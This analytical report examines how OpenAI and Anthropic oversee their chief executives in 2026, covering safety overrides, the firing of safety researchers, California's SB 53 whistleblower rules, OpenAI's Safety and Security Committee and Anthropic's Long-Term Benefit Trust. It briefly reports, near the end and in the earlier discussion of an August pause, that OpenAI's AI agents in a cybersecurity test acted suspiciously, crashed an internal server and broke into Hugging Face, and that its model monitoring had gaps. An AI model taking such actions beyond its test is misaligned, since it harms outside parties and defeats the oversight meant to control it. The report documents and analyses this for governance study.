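The Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or his designee, so Altman probably approved the pause or left it to a deputy, and he defended it in public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may have recommended the pause and persuaded him, or he may have wanted it before they did. The pause shows that OpenAI was willing to stop expensive work, but not that its safety staff could have stopped the work if Altman had disagreed.

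OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored work used. It also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. The pause therefore partly served to fix safeguards that were already incomplete before the break-in.

Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the accompanying safety report. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now explains at greater length that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. This caution is fair, and it would have been more useful on the day of release.

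Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). This is stronger evidence of restraint than the August pause, which was a response to a break-in that had already embarrassed the company.

### Which cases were overrides?

| Case | Safety objection before the decision | Who decided | Classification |
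|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Reportedly from OpenAI | Microsoft | Bypass by Microsoft; Altman allegedly withheld it from the board |
| Three GPT-4 enhancements | None reported | Altman chose what to tell the board | Alleged misinforming of the board |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Murati doubted that it could skip review | Murati sent it to the DSB | Alleged attempt at a bypass |
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Staff felt rushed | Company leaders | Haste |
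| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Testers' doubts | Not named | Override |
| Superalignment compute | Leike's complaint | Murati rejected the complaint | Starving the objectors |
| AGI Readiness team | None reported | Not named | Reorganisation |
| Adult mode | Council's unanimous opposition | Altman announced it; OpenAI shelved it | Override avoided |
| Preparedness team | None reported | Not named | Reorganisation |
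| August 2026 pause | Not applicable | Not named | None: OpenAI stopped work |

The 2025 update to GPT-4o is the only case in which OpenAI's own evidence meets the definition of an override, though nobody has shown that the chief executive made the decision. Leike's dispute with Murati is the next strongest case, because an executive knowingly rejected a safety leader's complaint, but the account comes from unnamed sources and the dispute was about a budget. GPT-4 Turbo reflects worst on Altman personally because, if Murati's testimony is accurate, he tried to avoid a review that might have produced an objection.

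## What happens to employees who object, and what protects them?

An AI company can dismiss an employee who objects to a decision. The employee then loses any unvested shares and access to documents that might support the objection. California protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of its AI law. Someone who warns about a smaller danger usually has no legal protection unless the company is also breaking the law. Employees have achieved more by acting together, mainly on political questions and their own contracts, but no public evidence shows that staff alone have stopped a release.

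### What a company can take from a dissenter

Most employees in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. An employee who suspects retaliation therefore has to show why the company acted, and the company holds most of the evidence.

Much of the pay at AI companies comes as shares that "vest", meaning that employees earn them gradually. Suppose a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If the company dismisses the researcher after two years, $2 million never vests. The other $2 million should be safe, but shares in a private company have no open market. The researcher may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale, and the company can decide who takes part.

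Confidentiality agreements limit what an employee can show the public. OpenAI (2026) prohibits current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cites national security as a reason. The rule is sensible for a company with valuable secrets, but employees who warn the public often can't publish the test results behind their warning.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

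Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI also risked losing all their vested equity if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, or if they signed and broke it. Kelsey Piper, who reported this in Vox that month, wrote that they were forbidden to reveal that the agreement existed.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused, he put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

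Altman responded on X the day after Piper's article. He acknowledged that OpenAI's exit papers had included a provision about cancelling equity, but said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He also said he hadn't known about the provision and should have.

Piper then published internal documents that cast doubt on this. The papers that set up the holding company for employees' equity gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' shares or stop them from selling. Altman had signed those papers in April 2023. Vox also obtained letters telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity.

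Altman's signature shows that he approved the power, but not that he had read the relevant clauses or knew how his staff were using them. Chief executives sign many long documents on their lawyers' advice. Even if he was telling the truth, he had given the company a powerful means of silencing critics and failed to notice it for a year.

Within days, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released former employees from the non-disparagement terms they had signed, except where the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the change to media coverage and say that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

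OpenAI's threat to cancel shares could work even if the company never carried it out, because an employee deciding whether to speak could not know that it never would. No one can know how many warnings former employees kept to themselves.

### Dismissals with two explanations

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had checked a document about future safety and security measures for sensitive material, then sent it to three outside researchers for comment. He considered this normal practice at OpenAI.

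He had also sent some directors a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. The company formally warned him for sending it. By his account, OpenAI later told him that the memo was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns, including those he took to the board, had led to his departure.

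Aschenbrenner admits sharing the document, so OpenAI had a possible reason to dismiss him. Whether it was the real reason depends partly on how the company treated others who shared similar drafts, and those records are not public. The reported warning over the memo matters more for oversight of the chief executive, because staff will hesitate to alert the directors to a danger if they can be reprimanded for it.

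In January 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive. Weeks earlier, according to Sayidali and colleagues, she had objected to adult mode, the plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

The timing is suspicious, but the male employee's complaint may still have been genuine. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern, though they are campaigning for a stronger whistleblower law and so have a reason to see one. Their argument that almost nobody in Beiermeister's position could prove retaliation is more convincing. OpenAI shelved adult mode, which she had opposed, two months after firing her. By then its outside advisers and investors had objected too.

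In the most recent dispute, OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's first explanation, that an investigation had confirmed breaches of its procedures. All three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

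Two of the three had helped investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, when OpenAI let them examine its records of the attack. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him saying OpenAI fired him over "the way I communicated with METR". He said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

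Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed access to the inbox for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it afterwards. This explains why she had access, but not whether she used it after she stopped needing it.

OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company may have good reasons not to publish the details, such as protecting other employees. If the researchers' accounts are accurate, however, OpenAI also withheld the details from them, which those reasons don't explain.

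Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three researchers addressed an open letter to the SSC, the SAG and a Mission Advisory Council, which advise on or oversee safety at OpenAI. They warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers. An unnamed OpenAI research leader replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

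None of this proves retaliation. But even if OpenAI acted properly, its remaining safety staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working closely with outsiders, and don't know exactly how much of this work is allowed.

### Who can use California's law

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also added protections for AI whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The protections took effect in January 2026.

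California's law protects a narrow group of employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. A tester on a safety team would qualify, but a product engineer who came across the same danger probably would not. The company may not use contracts or internal rules to stop covered employees from making protected reports.

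An employee can report a breach of SB 53, such as a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. Employees can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, in the wording summarised by CalMatters. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) puts the threshold for such a risk at 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

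Protection also depends on who receives the report. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the California attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers as eligible recipients. Managers with authority over the employee also qualify, but journalists and independent evaluators such as METR do not.

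Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. An employee who reports receives monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors receive quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). The summaries give directors a source of information that the chief executive does not control, but they could arrive weeks after the release that prompted the report.

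An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and if the company loses, it may have to pay the employee's legal fees. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation during the case. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps with the difficulty that Beiermeister's case illustrates, because the company has to prove its explanation.

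SB 53 probably would not have helped Beiermeister, since erotica and child safety fall well short of its catastrophic threshold. Wang, Korbak and Balesni probably counted as covered employees, but talking to METR was not a protected report. To use the Act, they would need to show that they had also reported a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to a protected recipient, and that the report contributed to their dismissal.

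In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) is critical overall but welcomes the law's secure internal channel and its requirement to tell employees about their rights. Those notices matter because an employee who doesn't know the list of protected recipients can easily lose protection by reporting to someone who isn't on it.

### Washington and Europe

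The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025 and sent it to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 1792* lists the bill as still in committee, and in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it before passing it.

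The bill would protect more people than SB 53. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes protection for employees and independent contractors who report AI violations or security vulnerabilities to their employer, regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could turn to the Labor Department or a federal court. The bill's definition of a violation also includes failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, with no minimum number of deaths, even if no other law forbids the conduct.

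Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but say it might not protect evaluators whom companies contract to test their models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The second gap matters because the main American rules for these companies currently come from states such as California. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

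European protection is broader in some ways. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers former employees, job applicants, contractors, shareholders and board members as well as current staff. It protects reports of breaches of EU law, and since August 2026 these have included breaches of the EU's AI Act.

The directive can even protect someone who goes to the media. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the person must have already reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, or reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public. They may also qualify if they expect that involving an authority would lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. These rules are of limited use to the California staff who develop and test many of the most advanced models.

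### What the companies promise their own staff

OpenAI's internal policy covers far more than the law requires. An employee can raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include weak protections against misuse, gaps in launch procedures and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework. The policy forbids retaliation, which it defines to include dismissing someone, isolating them or reducing their responsibilities.

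OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. If an employee reports fraud, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether anyone broke a rule. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two working days and normally gives an update within 30 days. If an employee reports that a launch is dangerous, the Compliance team discusses it with experts to check whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. Under the company's policy, this is not a formal investigation and has no deadline.

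OpenAI's safety framework allows Altman to approve a release after reading the SAG's advice against it. If he did and an employee complained, Compliance could correctly conclude that an informed person with the authority to decide had done so. The policy allows Compliance to pass the concern to the SSC but doesn't require it to.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI supports AI whistleblowers and had given OpenAI detailed comments on the previous version, so it was partly judging how well the company had followed its advice. The assessment predates Anthropic's revised policy.

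Anthropic's policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI noted that an earlier version was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other documents Anthropic had not published dealt with lawbreaking and other misconduct. That version offered anonymous reporting through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, and appeared to cover research partners as well as employees. According to Anthropic, the revised version, introduced internally in February 2026 and published in March, has more reporting channels. It also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help those who are worried but not ready to accuse anyone.

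OpenAI's policy is more useful than Anthropic's to an employee who objects to a lawful decision. Under Anthropic's policy, an employee must report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and version 3 removed many of the fixed requirements that a release could breach. An employee who finds the executives' written reasons for a release unconvincing may therefore have no violation to report. At OpenAI, the same employee could start a review, although it might change nothing.

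### When a dangerous decision breaks no law

In the earlier hypothetical, a company launches a model on Friday despite its safety team's warning about hacking. On Monday, a tester reports the launch to California's attorney general. The tester works on risk, and SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, so whether the law protects the tester depends on what the report reveals.

If the company ignored its own framework, the tester is reporting a breach of SB 53. But if the framework lets the chief executive accept the remaining risk, there may have been no breach, and the tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the hacking could cause a catastrophe. If the likely harm were $20 million in stolen money, SB 53 would not protect the report. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but only when they report a suspected violation of law.

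Even a protected report might not affect the launch. The attorney general can seek penalties for violations of SB 53, but not for a decision that complies with the Act. The tester might keep their job while the model stayed on sale. If the tester gave the results to a newspaper instead, the company could probably dismiss them for breaching confidentiality.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that prohibit criticism over risks, and to set up anonymous channels to directors, regulators and independent experts. If those channels failed, they wanted companies not to retaliate against staff who made risk-related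 information public.

California law now requires large developers to have the anonymous channel, though without the independent experts. Booth describes SB 53's protections as a response to concerns that employees at these companies had raised. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms the month before the letter, so the letter cannot have been the cause. Neither California law nor OpenAI policy has met the request that employees be allowed to make confidential information public.

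### What staff have changed by acting together

Employees' bargaining power comes mostly from how hard they are to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the best researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep such people. In 2023, OpenAI employees' threat to leave had helped Altman return.

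The clearest recent success for employees who objected was over a personal political donation, not a decision about a model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

Employees also told Curi that they had helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers instead of resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California. Staff pressure was probably one of several reasons. OpenAI attributed its positions to how quickly its technology was advancing, and people close to the companies said executives were also responding to a political backlash.

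The effect on the pace of development is harder to establish. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced work so that safety could catch up. When OpenAI paused in August, it gave other reasons and did not mention the letter.

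In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices. Several current employees endorsed his concerns. News of the resignation spread widely online, and Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI joined Anthropic in promising to do so. Coxon may have hastened the essay, but the order of events doesn't prove it, and Amodei was also responding to a summer of serious incidents. Both companies may have found it easier to endorse a slower pace because they knew so many employees supported one.

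David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and explained why in The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, that this approach was no longer safe, and that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which use several layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed".

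OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring. It had already announced much of this work, so the reply does not show that Robinson changed anything. Resignations had also brought public attention to safety earlier in the year. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described researchers leaving OpenAI and Anthropic in February with warnings about the risks. But researchers who resign can no longer object to decisions from inside the company.

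*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe debates over the companies' most capable unreleased models. By November, many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

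These accounts are anonymous and describe a continuing argument, so they are not evidence of an override. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. Neither company said that warnings from staff had prompted these measures.

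Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." Doing so would also leave the public with much less to examine. Employees and any outside evaluators the company admitted would be almost the only people who could notice that an executive had made a dangerous decision.

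## Can OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust restrain a chief executive?

On paper, both bodies can restrain a chief executive. A committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt the release of a model, and its chair testified in 2026 that it had twice formally asked for a delay. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can rarely stop a release itself, but it elects most of the directors, who could overrule or dismiss the chief executive. No chief executive has publicly defied either body, so nobody knows who would prevail in a dispute.

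### What OpenAI's foundation owns and controls

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which its nonprofit still controls. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had investigated the restructuring for a year and a half because his office supervises charities' assets. Fortune (2025) reported that Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection" and that Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan in court. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions that the two offices obtained in return. The campaign, which had urged both offices to block the plan, called the result "a substantial improvement" on OpenAI's first proposal but still contrary to the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

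The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns a minority of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026) values the stake at close to $200 billion. The foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, not from the size of its stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, Class N gives the foundation's board "sole power" to appoint the company's directors, and also the power to remove them. The memorandum does not call the removal power "sole", so other stockholders may have some say in removals.

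The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or, with an exception for acquisitions, create new shares that can vote for directors. Before the foundation agrees to give up its power to appoint directors, it must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice. Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

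The board of OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's board, which can dismiss Altman. But in September 2026 every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both. If the company's directors let Altman ignore a serious warning, the foundation could replace them only if they voted to remove themselves. One advantage of the overlap is that the foundation's directors hear whatever the company's directors hear.

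The attorneys general tried to reduce this overlap. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not sit on the company's board. Kolter counts as one. In September 2026, a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the other. It had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but both joined the company's board as well as the foundation's. Each also runs a company that is a large enough customer for OpenAI to feature it on its website.

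One condition requires the company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors must balance the two, as directors of a PBC normally do. An OpenAI director who votes to hold back a profitable model is therefore on firmer legal ground than an Anthropic director who does the same. In Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise the campaign, called this rule one of the deal's two "silver linings". The other was the power of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a release.

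### The committee that Altman left

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, shortly after Jan Leike resigned. Its first members included Altman and three other directors, and its first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. As a member, Altman would have helped judge releases he had approved. He left that September, when the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee and made Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair.

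Since the restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee has belonged to the foundation rather than the company. It can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release. It can therefore stop a release it considers too dangerous without proving that Altman broke the Preparedness Framework.

The company also agreed to sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. That right goes well beyond the board's power to reverse decisions under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring and, as of September 2026, had not updated it to mention the SSC's new power. The SSC could stop a launch even if the chief executive had followed the framework exactly.

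The strength of this right depends on wording that OpenAI has not published. "Effective approval" could mean that no major model is released until the committee agrees, which would be a veto. It could also mean that a launch proceeds unless the committee objects in time, which would be a much weaker power if the committee learned of the launch late. OpenAI also has not publicly defined "safety and security". It is unclear, for example, whether the SSC could have blocked adult mode, since the main concerns about it were emotional dependence and exposure of minors rather than catastrophe.

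Kolter's position gives the committee some independent access to information. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information the company regularly shares with its directors, plus anything else it gives them about AI safety. But if Altman keeps something from the board, the memorandum gives Kolter no separate right to it.

### Two requests for a delay

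When OpenAI restructured, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business. By contrast, LAist quoted Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, as saying that the deal envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee.

Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 favours Bartlett. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

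Kolter had some reason to make his own committee sound effective, but he was under oath, and colleagues at OpenAI could have contradicted him. His account is good evidence that the SSC reviews at least some models before release and that its doubts have delayed releases. He did not name the models or explain the delays, so it isn't clear whether safety staff had objected to either release.

Altman may have accepted the delays because he respects the committee's authority, or because they were too short to be worth a fight. The company's agreement to a "request" also reveals little about whether it would obey an order it opposed. The SSC has shown that it can slow a release, which is more than Weissman had seen in 2025, but it hasn't shown that it can stop one Altman is determined to make.

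### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic's Trust has five seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Under these rules, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot appoint a trustee or decline to renew one, a protection that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks.

Anthropic's Trust had four trustees in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. They are experienced and hard to intimidate, but none made a career in AI safety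 research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. If Anthropic's testers and executives disagreed about whether a safeguard worked, the trustees would need someone to explain who was right.

The Trust's main power comes from a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number they can elect would grow gradually, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* ties the growth to time and fundraising. The Trust now fills four of the seven seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, keeps the Trust in control of a majority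 of seats.

Accounts differ on how much the trustees can do directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a Trust that can block important decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true, because the Trust has direct power over only some decisions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the Trust must consent when marginal risk plays a major role in the case for a release. The company must also notify the Trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. On most releases, the trustees have no vote and must rely on the directors they chose.

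Version 3.2 of the RSP gave the trustees better information through regular briefings and the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers. This partly makes up for their lack of technical background. When safety staff and executives disagree, the Trust can also get a second opinion from people the executives did not choose alone.

### A majority with an empty seat

In early October 2026 the Trust could elect four of the board's seven directors, but its directors held only three of the six votes because one seat was empty. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and loops found that the trustees had not replaced him. The remaining directors elected by the Trust were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The other three were Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's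 president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors elected.

Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the Trust's three directors had voted to stop a release and the other three had voted to continue, Amodei would have had the deciding vote on his own decision. He would probably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his dismissal, but three votes out of six would not normally have been enough to dismiss him anyway.

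The trustees could have filled the seat, so they were responsible for the vacancy, not management. It still matters because a crisis could come before they appoint a replacement. Filling every seat would not guarantee a check on Amodei either. The Trust's directors have legal duties to the company and use their own judgement, so the trustees cannot order them to vote against him. The trustees can only remove those directors and appoint others.

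Daniela Amodei chairs Anthropic's board and works for the chief executive it supervises. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put her on the board's nominations and governance committee. But the safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell, whom the Trust put on the board. Safety staff who wanted a director's attention would do best to approach them first.

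### Can the founders get rid of the Trust?

Anthropic's seven co-founders, including both Amodeis, plan to hold a special share, called Class F, that will carry 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many shares the company sells. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* noted that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. Judging from Lichtenberg's figures, the seven together own roughly 10% of the company.

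This gives Dario Amodei less power than Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. He can't cast the founders' votes alone, because a majority of the co-founders must agree on how to use them. If they can't agree, those votes are cast the way public shareholders vote. Even if the founders all agree, they can't vote out the Trust's directors, because only the Class T share carries that power. So most of Anthropic's directors, unlike Meta's, could vote to dismiss their chief executive without facing his votes at the next election.

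The founders' best chance would be to change the Trust itself. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. loops found no such override in the company's charter, which requires the Trust's consent to convert its share, and inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Bilanz reported four days before the October filing that the Trust's terms were still undisclosed.

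*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that a badly drafted agreement could leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody intended it. The warning was fair, because the power to elect directors gives trustees little control if the people they supervise can cancel it.

The filing also creates Class E shares, which are for employees other than the co-founders and carry votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, Amodei would need the support of most of his co-founders and then of the staff to do so.

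Whether this protects the Trust depends on the employees. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the directors, and a popular Amodei might win the same way. But many of Anthropic's employees have worried openly about the company's models, and they might refuse to help him if they believed he was ignoring a real danger. The trustees would then be safer than if he needed only the support of investors, who have more to gain from a quick release.

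### The Friday launch at both companies

Take the invented Friday launch again, which the chief executive approves despite the safety staff's warning about hacking.

At OpenAI, the SSC would probably already be reviewing the model, if this is the kind of major release that Kolter described. It would learn of the launch before Friday, but the published rules don't require Altman to tell it that his advisers had objected. Kolter might hear about the objections at a board meeting, or a worried employee might use the company's reporting channel, though Compliance decides whether to pass the concern to the SSC. Once the committee knows, it can halt the release without considering the company's lost revenue.

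Altman can't dismiss the committee's members on his own. The foundation's board presumably can, and he has one vote on it. Most of his fellow directors also serve the company that wants to launch. OpenAI must warn California before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require a warning before a change of members. OpenAI must also notify Delaware in advance of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include removing committee members.

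At Anthropic, Amodei needs the agreement of the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) before a launch. If the RSO agrees, the board and the Trust promptly receive the staff's criticism, but the launch has to wait for them only if it depends heavily on the marginal-risk argument.

The trustees could ask for an outside review, but a proper review is unlikely to be ready by Friday. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell could call for an urgent board meeting and try to stop the launch. With the fourth seat empty, they would need one more vote, from Razavi or one of the Amodeis. If they lost, the trustees could fill the seat and the board could vote again, perhaps the following week, but the model would already be public by then.

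| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the objection | SSC, if management, Kolter's board papers or staff reveal it | Board and Trust receive the staff's criticism |
| How soon | Possibly before release | Promptly after the executives decide |
| Who can stop the release | SSC | Board majority; Trust only if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Who can remove the stopper | Foundation's board, which includes Altman | Trust removes its directors; trustees choose their own successors |
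| Who can dismiss the chief executive | Company's board | Company's board |

OpenAI is better equipped to stop a launch, since its committee can act directly and quickly. Anthropic has better warning systems, and the people who can intervene there, though slower to act, depend less on the chief executive's colleagues for their seats. Speed matters more in this example, because a hacking tool released on Friday can do damage over the weekend. Anthropic's arrangement may work better for a dispute that builds over months, such as one over a chief executive who keeps cutting the safety team's computing power, because there is no launch to stop and the Trust can gradually change who sits on the board.

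### What the overseers don't hear

A power to halt releases does not help against a danger that arises before release. OpenAI's staff made several decisions that proved important in the weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed cybersecurity tests three days later.

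Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone told the SSC about these events at the time. The committee's authority covers both the development and release of models, so it could have stepped in. But it mainly meets to review launches, and none was due, so it would have had little occasion to ask. OpenAI later announced that the SSC would oversee the investigation, which is a sensible job for it but began only after the break-in.

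The SSC also seems understaffed. All of its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The foundation had hired staff to give away money, but in September 2026 it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

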